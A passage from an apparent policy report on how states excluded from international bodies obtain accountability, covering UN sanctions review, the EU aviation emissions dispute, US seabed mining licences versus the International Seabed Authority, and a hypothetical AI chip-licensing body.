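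The argument about fairness began before any EU court had ruled for Kadi. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for fair procedures in 2004, and world leaders endorsed the idea at a UN summit in 2005. The Council set up the Focal Point in 2006, when Kadi had lost in the lower court and was waiting for his appeal. But the Focal Point did little more than forward letters, and the Council accepted an independent investigation only after a court had annulled part of the law that enforced its list. Moral pressure probably got fairness onto the agenda, and the court rulings then made it harder for the Council to do nothing.

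In Grant and Keohane's terms, the courts held the EU and Switzerland legally accountable. The Council faced something closer to a negotiation constraint, because it had to improve its procedures to keep the cooperation it needed. The Ombudsperson then added a weak form of accountability within the UN, with a standard, an investigation and a recommendation that is hard to reject. But the Council created the office and can let it lapse. The current mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

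The Council's motives for reform hardly matter to someone who has just regained access to their bank account, but they matter more to people on sanctions lists that produced fewer lawsuits. If the Council reforms only under pressure, it has little reason to go further than the pressure requires.

### Lists and cases the reforms did not reach

In 2025, 536 of the Council's 879 listings, or 61 percent, fell outside the Ombudsperson's mandate. They belonged to fourteen other sets of sanctions, including those on North Korea's weapons programmes and the conflict in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. People on those lists must use the Focal Point.

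According to Biersteker and van den Herik, all 13 challenges to UN listings that courts concluded from 2018 to 2023 came from people and companies without access to the Ombudsperson. None concerned the terrorism list. Some courts had begun to refuse cases until the applicant had tried the Ombudsperson, so the office seems to have drawn disputes away from the courts, as its supporters hoped.

Aisha Gaddafi, a daughter of the former Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, brought one of the later cases. An EU court annulled the EU's travel restrictions on her in 2021, and the EU lost its appeal in April 2023. That October the UN's Libya committee lifted her travel ban, though her assets remain frozen. The Libyan government supported her request, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuit contributed.

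In July 2024 the Council expanded the Focal Point's role. It can now spend up to four months gathering information and two months arranging a dialogue between the applicant and the governments concerned. It then writes a report, but may not explicitly recommend a decision. When Biersteker and van den Herik wrote, the Secretary-General had not appointed anyone to the new role, largely because the permanent members disagreed. Biersteker and van den Herik also fear that the Focal Point could become the normal procedure and lower the Ombudsperson's higher standard.

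The Ombudsperson is also less secure than a judge. In November 2023, the Office of the Ombudsperson (2023) complained that its working arrangements depended on the goodwill of current UN officials and "could easily be overridden or dismantled". Richard Malanjum, the Ombudsperson at the time of the 2025 report, worked on a consultant's contract that depended on budget approval. A shortage of UN cash forced him to postpone an interview with one applicant, and slow translation delayed other cases. He submitted his resignation in March 2025.

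Disputes among the great powers have since disrupted the sanctions committees. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) found that the Council had failed to agree on chairs for any of them in the first half of 2026. China and Russia did not recognise the revival of UN sanctions on Iran, and Council members settle all the chairs as a package. A missing chair does not stop every case. The 1267 committee removed Dumont from its list while waiting for a new chair in early 2025. But the dispute over Iran did not concern fair procedure, and no European court could resolve it.

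Even a successful applicant may not return to a normal life, because banks sometimes still treat a former listing as a sign of risk. The market enforcement that strengthened the money-laundering blacklist can therefore continue after the UN has removed someone from its list.

### Whose courts could refuse

The lawsuits worked because the Council relies on governments to enforce its sanctions, and courts in Europe could annul the asset freezes that governments imposed there. European courts decided 42 of the 50 cases that Biersteker and van den Herik list, including 29 in the EU's own courts. François Bozizé, a former president of the Central African Republic, brought the only case from an African court, in Bangui.

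The Council took the European cases seriously partly because of the size of the EU's financial system. Officials also worried that other countries would follow if Europe stopped enforcing binding resolutions. The judgment also bound two of the Council's permanent members, France and the United Kingdom, because both belonged to the EU in 2008. In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck down part of the British order that enforced the 1267 list, because Parliament had never authorised ministers to deprive people of access to a court in this way.

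Kadi also sued in the United States, which had put him on its own sanctions list, but a federal court in Washington ruled against him in March 2012. The ruling left the Council's most powerful member free to keep enforcing the sanctions. If no other court had heard him, the Council would have had little reason to change anything.

An excluded state can use its own courts to gain this kind of influence only over decisions that the body needs it to carry out. European judges could unfreeze a bank account in Europe, but they could not have ordered the Council to send a shipment it had decided to withhold. A country refused AI chips would want something closer to an order to send the shipment.

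## Foreign governments and the EU's aviation emissions charge

The European Union could enforce its climate law on any aircraft that landed at its airports, whereas the Security Council needed European governments to enforce its sanctions. In 2008 the EU decided that, from 2012, airlines would have to hold emission permits for every flight into or out of its territory, including the parts flown over other countries. Governments outside the EU had no vote on the decision. China, India, the United States and other countries resisted, and the EU suspended the rule for long-haul flights before the first bills were due.

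### Paying for the whole flight

The EU's Emissions Trading System caps the carbon dioxide that large polluters may emit and issues permits to match. Each year a company surrenders one permit for every tonne it emitted. A company that runs short can buy permits from one with some to spare.

Airlines joined the EU's emissions trading system on 1 January 2012. Transport & Environment's *ICAO Council discussion on including aviation in the EU-ETS* (2011) sets out the terms. The cap was 97 percent of the sector's 2004–2006 emissions in the first year and 95 percent from 2013, and airlines would at first get 85 percent of their permits free. The campaign group expected the industry to pay about €1.1 billion in 2012, equivalent to a fuel tax of 1.2 cents a litre.

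Foreign governments objected less to the price than to being charged for emissions outside EU airspace. An airline flying from Los Angeles to Paris needed permits for the fuel it burned over the United States and the Atlantic. The EU could have charged only for fuel burned in its own airspace, but the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, had called that approach "impracticable". The law allowed the European Commission to exempt incoming flights from a country that took its own measures to reduce the climate impact of its flights to Europe.

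### The airlines' case in the EU's own court

In December 2009 three American airlines challenged the law in the High Court in London, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court upheld the law on 21 December 2011 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2011).

The Court let the airlines rely on three rules of customary international law: each state has sovereignty over its airspace, no state may claim the high seas, and everyone is free to fly over them. These rules create obligations between states, but the Court accepted that a company could invoke them against a law that imposed duties on it. But the Court would look only for "manifest errors", because customary rules are less precise than treaties.

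The Court found that the EU had not exceeded its jurisdiction. An aircraft at a European airport is physically in the EU and therefore under its full jurisdiction. The airline had chosen to fly there, and one that only crossed European airspace would owe nothing. The EU could require airlines using its airports to meet its environmental standards, and could count emissions from the whole journey when calculating how many permits an airline owed. The Court also noted that EU law can apply to pollution inside the EU even when part of the cause lies outside.

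The Court's reasoning has some logic, since the EU was not telling airlines how to fly over Canada. But an airline that must pay for every tonne it emits there has much the same reason to burn less fuel as it would under a Canadian charge. By the same reasoning, any government with a valuable enough market could charge for conduct almost anywhere. The Court also applied a lighter review to the sovereignty of foreign states than to the fundamental rights Kadi had relied on, which it reviewed in full.

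### From Delhi to Moscow

Governments had begun to organise while the case was pending. In June 2011 South Africa asked for a discussion in the ICAO Council, the agency's 36-member governing body. India then invited the council's non-EU members and some other states to Delhi, where 21 governments adopted a *Joint Declaration* (2011) on 30 September. They called the plan "inconsistent with applicable international law" and urged the EU to leave non-EU airlines out.

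On 2 November a majority of the ICAO Council adopted the declaration over European objections, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *EDF decries continued skirmishes in ICAO Council over aircraft pollution caps* (2011). EU officials had expected to lose, because 26 of the 36 members had backed the proposal and EU countries held only eight seats. In their briefing note, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation of the 194th session of the ICAO Council* (2011), they doubted that the decision would be legally binding and recommended defending the law "robustly and calmly". The EU went ahead even though the states outside it had a majority in an organisation to which both sides belonged.

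The governments then turned to threats. On 16 December Hillary Clinton, the US Secretary of State, sent EU officials a letter that listed 43 countries opposed to the charge and warned of "appropriate action". DW's *Chinese refusal* (2012) reported that in February 2012 China barred its airlines from joining the scheme, or raising fares because of it, without official approval. China could still relent by granting approval, and its airlines had already signed up to a registry for free permits.

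Later that month 23 governments signed a second declaration in Moscow. Third World Network's *TWN Info Service on Climate Change* (2012) reproduces the text, which lists measures that each government would consider:

- forbidding its airlines to take part in the scheme
- bringing a formal dispute under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind ICAO
- checking whether the scheme broke World Trade Organization rules, and acting on the result
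- imposing extra charges on EU airlines or demanding their flight data
- halting talks on new routes for EU airlines and reviewing existing air agreements
- warning EU companies on its territory about possible reprisals

Russia's deputy transport minister also raised the possibility of bringing back fees for flights over Siberia. But the coalition was loose. No government had to use any of the measures, and the final text dropped a proposal to reopen trade agreements in other sectors. Colombia, Egypt, Malaysia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had signed in Delhi but did not sign in Moscow. The EU dismissed the threats as "hypothetical".

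### Aircraft orders and the suspension

In March 2012 Airbus said that the Chinese government was refusing to approve orders for 35 of its A330 jets over the EU's emissions charge, and that orders for ten A380s were at risk. Eco-Business' *Airbus says China blocking orders over EU scheme* put the combined list price of all 45 aircraft at $12 billion. Airbus had an interest in getting the rule changed, but China's later release of A330 orders supports its account.

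An economist writing on VoxEU in 2012 thought such threats were unlikely to be credible. The Airbus orders were worth only several billion euros, while the EU had imported €292 billion of goods from China in 2011, so China had far more to lose from a trade war. The EU backed down later that year. Comparing totals probably missed how unevenly the losses would fall. Airbus stood to lose large orders at once, and it lobbied hard. *Airbus to China* (Lewis 2013) describes a letter in which the company claimed partial credit for the EU's retreat and urged Beijing to recognise its support.

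The United States was also preparing to forbid its airlines to comply. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to this effect in October 2011, and President Barack Obama signed the final law on 27 November 2012. It allowed the transport secretary to ban American airlines from taking part if this was in the public interest. Under such a ban, surrendering permits to the EU would have broken American law, so the EU could have enforced its rule only by punishing airlines for obeying their own government.

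By the time Obama signed, the EU had already given way. On 9 November the ICAO Council agreed to set up a high-level group to study a global scheme. In response, the EU's climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, asked to "stop the clock" on the charge for flights to and from Europe until after ICAO's assembly in autumn 2013, according to IISD (2012). Flights within Europe stayed in the system. A year earlier, EU officials had insisted that even a very short suspension would need a legislative process that normally takes two years or more.

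China released the aircraft orders in stages. SHINE's *China secures huge Airbus deal* reported an April 2013 order for 60 Airbus planes, including 18 A330s. China released further A330 orders, worth more than $6 billion, during a state visit to Paris in March 2014, according to South China Morning Post's *China signs deal to extend domestic production of Airbus A320*.

### The global scheme that replaced the rule

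In 2016 ICAO agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), under which airlines buy credits from projects that are supposed to reduce emissions elsewhere. Brazzola (2026), in *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy*, compares CORSIA unfavourably with the EU's system.

| | EU rule for 2012 | CORSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | All flights to or from an EU airport | International flights between participating states |
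| Emissions that need permits or credits | All, with 85 percent of permits free at first | Only those above 85 percent of the 2019 level |
| Limit on emissions | A fixed cap | None |
| What airlines buy | Permits from a capped market | Credits from climate projects |
| Price per tonne in 2026 | €66–93 | $10–22 |

If emissions on CORSIA routes rise to 10 percent above their 2019 level, airlines must buy credits for 25 of every 110 tonnes they emit. This costs them between $2 and $5 per tonne emitted. On flights within Europe, where free permits ended in 2026, airlines pay the full EU price for every tonne.

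The original rule would have been much more lenient than today's European system. Airlines that kept their emissions at the 2004–2006 level would have received free permits for about 82% of them. The larger difference is in what they would have bought to cover the rest. An extra EU permit comes out of a fixed total, so another company has to emit less. A CORSIA credit may come from a project that would have gone ahead anyway, and Brazzola notes that the quality of many credits is disputed.

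CORSIA is also voluntary until 2027 and excludes flights to or from non-participating countries, so it covers only about 60 percent of emissions from international flights. The non-participants include China, India, Brazil and Russia, all of which signed the Delhi and Moscow declarations supporting action through ICAO.

### The 2026 review

The EU has renewed its exemption for long-haul flights several times, most recently until early 2027. EU law required the Commission to assess by 1 July 2026 whether ICAO had strengthened CORSIA enough. A negative finding would require the Commission to propose charging flights beyond Europe "as appropriate", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. One test was whether CORSIA covered at least 70 percent of global aviation emissions (Euronews, 2026).

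On 17 July 2026 the Commission found that CORSIA was not yet strong enough, but proposed only a partial extension of the emissions charge. From 2029 airlines would need permits for departing flights to places within 5,000 kilometres of the EU's geographical centre. This would cover a flight from Paris to Dubai but not one from Paris to New York. Arriving flights would stay exempt regardless of distance. Transport & Environment's *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights* calculates that 47 percent of European aviation would remain exempt and that the EU would forgo about €4.2 billion in revenue. According to GreenAir News, a new assessment in 2032 could lead the EU to include all departing flights or return to charging only for flights within Europe.

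Brazzola points out that the circle stops short of the United States and China, where a full extension would have the worst geopolitical consequences. This suggests that pressure from the two countries in 2012 still shapes what the EU will attempt. European airlines also lobbied against a full extension, when war in Iran had roughly doubled the price of jet fuel. The circle suits them because the EU would charge nothing for a direct flight from Paris to Singapore, but would require permits for the first leg of a trip with a change of planes in Dubai.

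Saudi Arabia and Qatar opposed the proposed extension of EU emissions trading at ICAO in November, according to airliners.de's *Ausweitung des EU-Emissionshandels stößt bei ICAO-Versammlung auf Widerstand* (2026). ICAO (2026) had objected on the day of the proposal that the extension would undermine the only globally harmonised measure. The European Parliament and member governments can still amend the plan, as Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026) explains.

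### Why this was mostly bargaining

The objecting governments accused the EU of violating the Chicago Convention, which recognises each state's sovereignty over its airspace. The EU replied that it regulated only take-offs and landings on its own territory. Article 84 of the convention provided a way to settle the dispute, with a right of appeal, but the governments that met in Moscow stopped short of using it. A formal case would have been slow, and they might have lost.

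The foreign governments did not fully agree on the standard for judging the scheme. China appealed to the principles of the UN climate convention, under which rich and poor countries have different responsibilities. The United States had objected to an ICAO resolution in 2010 because one paragraph would "unduly differentiate" among member states. Both governments wanted to keep their airlines out of the scheme, but they would have had trouble writing a common judgment against it.

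The sanction was lost trade, in aircraft and potentially in air routes. Most of this was a negotiation constraint in Grant and Keohane's sense, because the two sides had no agreed standard and no judge they both accepted. The order of events fits that reading, since the EU ignored the ICAO Council's majority in November 2011 and gave way only after China had held back aircraft orders and the American bill was close to becoming law.

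Peer pressure still made some difference. The EU had always said it would prefer a global scheme, so it was awkward to refuse once ICAO offered to study one. The high-level group also let Hedegaard present the suspension as a step toward that goal. The EU was bargaining too. ICAO had decided in 2004 not to develop a global trading system for aviation, and it seriously considered a global scheme only when a large market was about to charge everyone.

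### What poorer states gained

Many of the poorer countries behind the proposal to the ICAO Council had little at stake. Eight of the 26 countries had airlines that flew to Europe too rarely for the rule to apply: Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Colombia, Cuba, Guatemala, Paraguay, Peru and Uganda. Airlines from India, Brazil and South Africa each accounted for 1 percent or less of the emissions covered, compared with about 10 percent for American airlines.

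There are signs that the United States did much of the work behind the scenes. Transport & Environment found that the computer file of the Delhi declaration listed its author as "FAA", the US Federal Aviation Administration. An Indian official had said before the meeting that the United States "wanted a platform". India and South Africa also played active parts. India hosted the meeting, and South Africa had put the dispute on ICAO's agenda. It is harder to find anything that Uganda or Guatemala changed, and neither had aircraft orders on China's scale to withhold.

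Smaller states also benefited, because the EU suspended the rule by route rather than by the airline's nationality. Its officials had argued that exempting only foreign airlines would distort competition and seemed to breach the Chicago Convention's ban on discrimination. An Egyptian airline therefore got the same exemption as a Chinese one. When a rule must treat everyone alike, weaker outside states can benefit from the bargaining of powerful ones without any leverage of their own. They would not necessarily benefit if a licensing body could approve AI chips for one country at a time.

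Poorer countries had won a concession more specific to them at ICAO's 2010 assembly. According to Transport & Environment's *Fight to reduce air travel’s impact made harder at global aviation summit*, the resolution stated that measures to restrict emissions should exempt airlines from countries with less than 1 percent of the global market. The same assembly rejected an American-led attempt to keep an older text that would have let governments refuse to pay for EU permits. Some developing countries also earn money from CORSIA, because many of its cheap credits come from projects there, whereas the EU keeps the revenue from its permits. Neither the exemption clause nor the income from credits depended on the boycott of Airbus.

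The 2026 proposal shows that the shared relief was fragile. The EU can charge for flights to Egypt but not to China by limiting the charge to destinations within a circle on the map, while still treating all airlines on the same route alike.

### The carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism applies a similar charge to imported goods. Since its definitive phase began in January 2026, importers have owed a charge for the emissions from making products such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser abroad. The charge follows the price of EU emissions permits, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. The affected foreign governments had no vote on the mechanism, as with the aviation rule.

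Some tactics used against the aviation charge work less well against the EU's border charge. China could order its airlines not to surrender permits, but importers in the EU owe the border charge. A foreign government can forbid its steelmakers to supply emissions data, but the steelmakers would then risk losing European customers. It can still hold back aircraft orders or impose its own tariffs, since neither depends on who pays the charge.

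Powerful trading partners have obtained at least a promise from the EU, which committed in an August 2025 joint statement with the United States to work on additional flexibility in how it applied the charge. The EU also exempted importers of small quantities, whatever the country of origin, but the poorest countries have no general exemption.

The EU nevertheless brought the charge into force, and in July 2026 Brazzola called it "a recognised precedent" for climate measures with effects abroad. The same month, the Commission left flights to the United States and China out of its aviation proposal. The threat of retaliation did not stop the EU from charging for steel, but it evidently still limits what the EU will charge for.

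## The United States and the International Seabed Authority

A state that dislikes how an international body issues licences can try issuing its own, as the United States is doing for the deep seabed. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) licenses mineral exploration on the ocean floor outside any country's waters. The United States has never joined the ISA and is considering applications to mine some of the same places under American law. As of 5 December 2026, it had not granted any of the new applications, and nobody had started commercial mining under either system.

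### How the Authority works

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982 and in force since November 1994, created the Authority. All parties to the convention, now more than 170, are automatically members. The convention treats the seabed beyond national waters as the "common heritage" of humankind. No state may claim it, and mining there must benefit everyone, with particular attention to developing countries.

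The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks, describes the Authority's structure in *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). All member states sit in the Assembly, which elects a 36-member Council. Some Council seats go to large consumers and exporters of the kinds of minerals found on the seabed, and to countries that have invested in seabed mining. Others go to developing states with special interests, and the rest are allocated by geography. A 41-member Legal and Technical Commission reviews applications and advises the Council.

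A company needs a contract from the Authority and sponsorship from a member state. When developed countries apply for exploration rights, they also contribute areas that the Authority reserves for developing countries. The Authority has 31 active exploration contracts, 17 of them in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. This part of the Pacific may hold more cobalt, manganese and nickel than all known deposits on land.

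The Authority has not issued any contracts for commercial mining because it has not finished the rules, known as the mining code. It began drafting them in 2014 and hoped to finish by 2020. In 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state, invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to complete the code. The Authority missed that deadline and then another in 2025. Some of the delay is deliberate, since 46 countries now want a moratorium or a pause until scientists know more about the damage mining would do.

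Members haven't settled how to share the revenue either. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026), it is unclear whether countries outside the convention would get any. Those countries can attend meetings as observers and speak, but not vote. The United States has been an observer since 1998, and the State Department says that other delegations have generally respected and accepted its suggestions on the mining code.

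### Out by choice

In 1982 the Reagan administration refused to sign the convention because of its seabed mining provisions. Other industrialised countries also objected, and in 1994 governments removed many of the provisions these countries disliked. President Clinton sent the revised package to the Senate that October. The Senate has never approved it, partly because some senators believe that American companies already have the right to mine.

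The 1994 terms also created a permanent Council seat for the country with the world's largest economy when the convention took effect, which was the United States. Italy currently holds that seat. The Assembly re-elected Italy in July 2026 on the understanding that Italy would step aside if the United States joined.

The United States therefore has no vote, but it is in a very different position from a state that a licensing body refuses to admit. Malaysia could join the Antarctic Treaty only as a non-voting member, whereas the United States got the seabed rules rewritten without being a member, and other governments are still keeping a seat for it. Under the participation model, an outsider that can get a vote by joining has a weaker complaint about not having one. Joining would mean giving up some national control over mining, but every member has accepted the same loss.

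### Licences from Washington

Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980 as a stopgap until an international system was in place. One of its stated purposes was to encourage agreement on the treaty, which the United States later refused to sign. The act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issue American companies licences to explore the international seabed and permits to mine it.

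NOAA licensed four sites in 1984. Companies later gave up two of them, and the defence company Lockheed Martin holds the other two. Lockheed put off exploring at sea because it wanted the Authority to recognise its licences, which would require the United States to join the convention. NOAA warned in 2017 that rights under American law "are not secured internationally". In 2021 the Authority banned its members from mining in an area that overlaps one of Lockheed's sites.

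President Trump tried to revive the system on 24 April 2025 with an executive order requiring NOAA to speed up its reviews. Five days later the Canadian firm The Metals Company (TMC) applied through its American subsidiary, TMC USA, for two exploration licences and a mining permit. Two other TMC subsidiaries already held ISA exploration contracts for much of the same seabed, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. TMC USA amended its exploration application that July (NOAA, 2025).

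In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for a licence and a permit together, and TMC USA did so the next day. NOAA must still find an application "fully compliant", which means only that it contains the required information. The agency must then certify the application and prepare an environmental impact statement before it can issue the licence or permit.

*U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (Congressional Research Service, 2026, updated 18 November) is the main source for NOAA's decisions so far. The source for the last finding of compliance is an announcement by Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026).

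| Date | NOAA's decision |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Issued four exploration licences |
| 1994 | Reissued one of the four, which its holder had given up, to a consortium that included Lockheed Martin |
| 2017 and 2022 | Extended Lockheed Martin's two licences, most recently to June 2027 |
| May 2026 | Certified one of TMC USA's exploration applications |
| By 18 November 2026 | Had found seven applications from five companies fully compliant |
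| Announced 4 December 2026 | Found an exploration application from Deep Sea Minerals fully compliant |

NOAA has never issued a mining permit. The Metals Company (TMC) expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). However, Hupp's *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations* (2026) indicates that this decision concerns certification, so a favourable one would not allow TMC to start mining. In May, the company had expected a final decision by the end of March 2027, according to S&P Global.

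The United States also awarded its first seabed exploration leases in its own waters in November 2026. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. A different American law governs those leases, and the Authority has no jurisdiction over them.

### Objections and the duty not to recognise

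When TMC announced its plans in March 2025, the Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. China later accused the United States of disregarding international law for selfish reasons. The American argument rests on the rule that treaties do not bind states that have not joined them. The legal scholar James Kraska adds that the United States has objected to the convention's seabed rules so persistently that they could not bind it as customary law either.

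The Authority cannot stop NOAA from issuing a permit, but its members can make the permit less useful. The convention forbids them to recognise mining rights acquired outside its rules, and the Authority says they should also prevent their citizens and companies from taking part. TMC depends on companies from member states, including its Dutch-Swiss engineering partner, Allseas, and a South Korean investor, the metals firm Korea Zinc. Experts cited by the Congressional Research Service say that if a member let its companies help, another member could take it to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

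This is probably the members' strongest sanction, but it requires governments to act against their own businesses. In July 2026 the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, a campaign group, was still urging them to do so, as Oceanographic reported.

That month every member at the annual session supported the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining on the international seabed. But they could not agree to ask the tribunal's seabed chamber for an opinion on the legal consequences of mining outside the convention. American delegates told the Council that their government had so far only announced that it had received applications. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not report them mentioning that NOAA had certified one of those applications two months earlier.

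### The inquiry into contractors

The Authority has more direct power over companies that hold its contracts, because it could fine them or suspend or end their contracts. In July 2025 the Council told its Legal and Technical Commission to pay particular attention to contractors that might be breaking their obligations. *Deep sea mining firm TMC gets veiled warning from global body* (Bottollier-Depois, 2025) called the wording a clear reference to TMC.

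In January 2026 Carvalho asked 21 contractors whether anything might put them in breach. All said no, and two argued that the request was unlawful. TMC's Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries then brought a case against the Authority before the seabed chamber. They argued that the inquiry was unfair, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

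On 18 July the chamber ordered the Authority to explain its procedures to the two companies but, as Greenpeace noted, refused to suspend the inquiry. The order resembles the European courts' rulings for Yassin Kadi in that it addressed how the Authority had treated the companies without deciding the underlying accusation. The companies could bring this case because they held contracts with the Authority and member states sponsored them, whereas TMC USA holds no such contract.

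The Council was meeting when the order arrived, and in the same session it extended the Nauruan subsidiary's contract, which was about to expire. The International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026) states that the extension is "strictly without prejudice" to the inquiry. The decision also gives the contractors until the end of the Council's second meeting in 2027 to answer the Authority's questions. If both timetables hold, the United States will decide on TMC's permit before the Authority finishes investigating whether TMC's subsidiaries broke their contracts.

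Nauru has little reason to press TMC. It agreed not to oppose the company's American applications in any forum, except to defend Nauru's own rights or reputation. Nauru told the Council that a member should not answer for the "independent sovereign acts of a non-party". This is a reasonable point about American actions, but it does not settle whether Nauru must control a company it sponsors.

### A check on a slow monopoly

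The case for a rival licensor is that the Authority is the only source of internationally recognised rights, so it can miss deadlines without losing applicants. If companies could apply to a second licensor, the Authority would have to work faster or the industry would develop without it.

The delays have hurt contractors. In its July 2026 decision, the Council acknowledged that contractors have been slowing their exploration and blame the lack of mining rules. Loke Marine Minerals, a Norwegian company with two ISA contracts, filed for bankruptcy in April 2025 and said that uncertainty over the rules had made it hard to raise money. Some observers think TMC went to Washington partly to pressure the Authority, although the company denies this.

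If that was the aim, it has not worked yet. Carvalho hoped to have a complete draft of the code by the end of 2026, but members ended their July session with a long list of disagreements. The Assembly, which must approve the final rules, does not hold its next annual session until July 2027. Delegates made progress on how to decide who really controls a contractor, a question that TMC's network of subsidiaries makes more urgent. But they had already debated it for several sessions, so the progress is hard to credit to the American applications. There is also little sign that members are loosening environmental rules to keep companies from leaving.

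A rival licensor puts pressure on the Authority only through the companies that apply for licences, which generally want faster approval and lower costs. A member that would prefer no mining may not mind if the companies give up on the Authority, provided they don't mine somewhere else. This resembles Grant and Keohane's market mechanism, with mining companies as the customers. Fishing communities and countries that export the same metals from mines on land have no comparable way to leave.

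If an AI licensing body had a rival, a developer that one body refused could apply to the other, provided it could also find chips. A country worried about a dangerous model would be worse off, because either body could approve the model.

An American licence is also a weaker substitute than it looks. Lockheed's long wait shows that a company may be reluctant to spend heavily on rights that most governments reject. Clifford Chance's *The race to mine the seabed* (2026) warns investors that competing legal systems create uncertainty. The more firmly ISA members refuse to recognise American permits, the less competition the Authority faces from them.

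The 1994 concessions are better evidence that a powerful outsider can change an international body's rules. Other governments made them while bargaining over membership, because they wanted the industrialised countries to join. The United States now has less to bargain with, because it accepted the concessions in principle and then stayed out.

### A way around the rules

On the other reading, the United States is helping companies escape obligations that other states accepted. The American applications overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved, partly to give developing countries a share in seabed mining. Greenpeace has also complained that TMC USA's applications used data that TMC's subsidiaries collected under their contracts with the Authority, which would mean the company used its rights under those contracts to help it bypass the Authority.

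The rival system could also become large. According to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, the areas in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone that companies have obtained or applied for under American law equal about half of what the international community has already designated for mining there. Some American applications overlap with one another.

American law requires NOAA to study the environmental effects and invite public comments, and people can challenge it in court. Two conservation groups sued in September 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). They accuse NOAA of certifying TMC USA's application without releasing the relevant documents. The Authority has not been fully open either, since its Council negotiated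 the July decision on contractors in private.

Countries that expected a share of the benefits would lose more. Trump's order asked officials to study whether an international system for sharing those benefits was feasible, but it did not commit the United States to one. A country that objects to an American permit has no vote on the decision, but it can send comments to NOAA. American delegates said in July that they welcomed such comments.

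The evidence up to December 2026 fits this second reading better. The United States has given companies an alternative to the Authority without getting the Authority to work faster. The damage so far is mostly to the Authority's standing, and it would become much worse if NOAA issued a mining permit and companies from member states helped use it.

### Without ships, capital or mining firms

A poor country outside the convention could easily copy the American law, but it would have no domestic mining companies to license. It might try to attract foreign companies with easy terms, but they would need ships, investors and buyers, most of them in countries that have promised not to recognise such rights. They would also have to trust a small government to defend their claim against almost every other country. No country other than the United States is known to accept applications to mine the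 international seabed on its own authority.

A poor country could attend the Authority's meetings as an observer, but delegations have more reason to listen to the United States as an observer because it can license its own companies. A poor country would do better to join, since membership would give it a vote in the Assembly and a chance of a Council seat. It could also sponsor a contractor without owning a ship. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Deep Sea Mining* describes how Nauru, Tonga and Jamaica all sponsor companies with foreign backers.

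Small members have used these rights for opposing purposes. Nauru triggered the two-year deadline in 2021, and Vanuatu got the 2026 Assembly to discuss whether scientists know enough for governments to make informed decisions about mining. Neither got the outcome it wanted, but both made much larger countries respond.

Membership is less useful to a government that can't afford to take part. Only 85 member states attended the July 2026 Assembly, and 49 members were at least two years behind on their contributions, for which they can lose their votes. The fund that helps people from developing countries attend the Authority's expert committees was repeatedly overdrawn. Sponsorship can also restrict a government, as when Nauru promised not to oppose TMC's American applications.

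Even so, a poor country can join the Authority by ratifying a treaty, whereas it would need an invitation from every council member to join the hypothetical AI licensing body.

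## Hierarchical, supervisory and fiscal accountability over the licensing body

An outside state could not directly use hierarchical, supervisory or fiscal accountability against the hypothetical AI licensing body unless it were invited to join. Only those who can dismiss a body's officials, overrule its decisions or cut its budget can use these mechanisms, and the twelve member governments hold all of those powers. An outside state could try to persuade a member to use them on its behalf, or ask for weaker rights that don't depend on a vote.

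### Dismissal, oversight and money

Suppose the government whose developer was refused 2,000 chips believes that a secretariat staff member wrote a biased security assessment. The director-general could discipline that person, and the government could write to request it. If the director-general ignored the letter, only the council could act.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can recall the director-general, who heads the secretariat, and decides whether to grant a second four-year term. This suggests that a director-general who wanted to stay would have to satisfy Washington and Beijing, and would risk little by offending a government outside the agreement.

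The hierarchy could even work against a state with the risk grievance, because that state would want staff who had warned about the model to be protected from their superiors. The draft treaty protects whistleblowers, including people who report a serious risk of human extinction, but only if they report to the coalition or one of its parties. An inspector who warned an outside government would not be protected.

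The council can correct a careless secretariat, but supervisory accountability fails when the outside state is complaining about the council itself. If the council refused the chips to shield members' companies, or licensed the dangerous model for its economic benefits, upholding the complaint would mean condemning its own decision. Each member government answers to its own public, and Grant and Keohane expect even democratic states to be biased against people who are not their citizens.

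Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council invite other countries to join its debates and see the sensitive information they need. This could be valuable to a government without a vote, but the council chooses whom to invite, and only parties to the treaty are eligible.

Fiscal accountability is the easiest of the three to rule out. Outside states pay nothing to the hypothetical body, so they cannot withhold money as the Soviet Union did from the UN.

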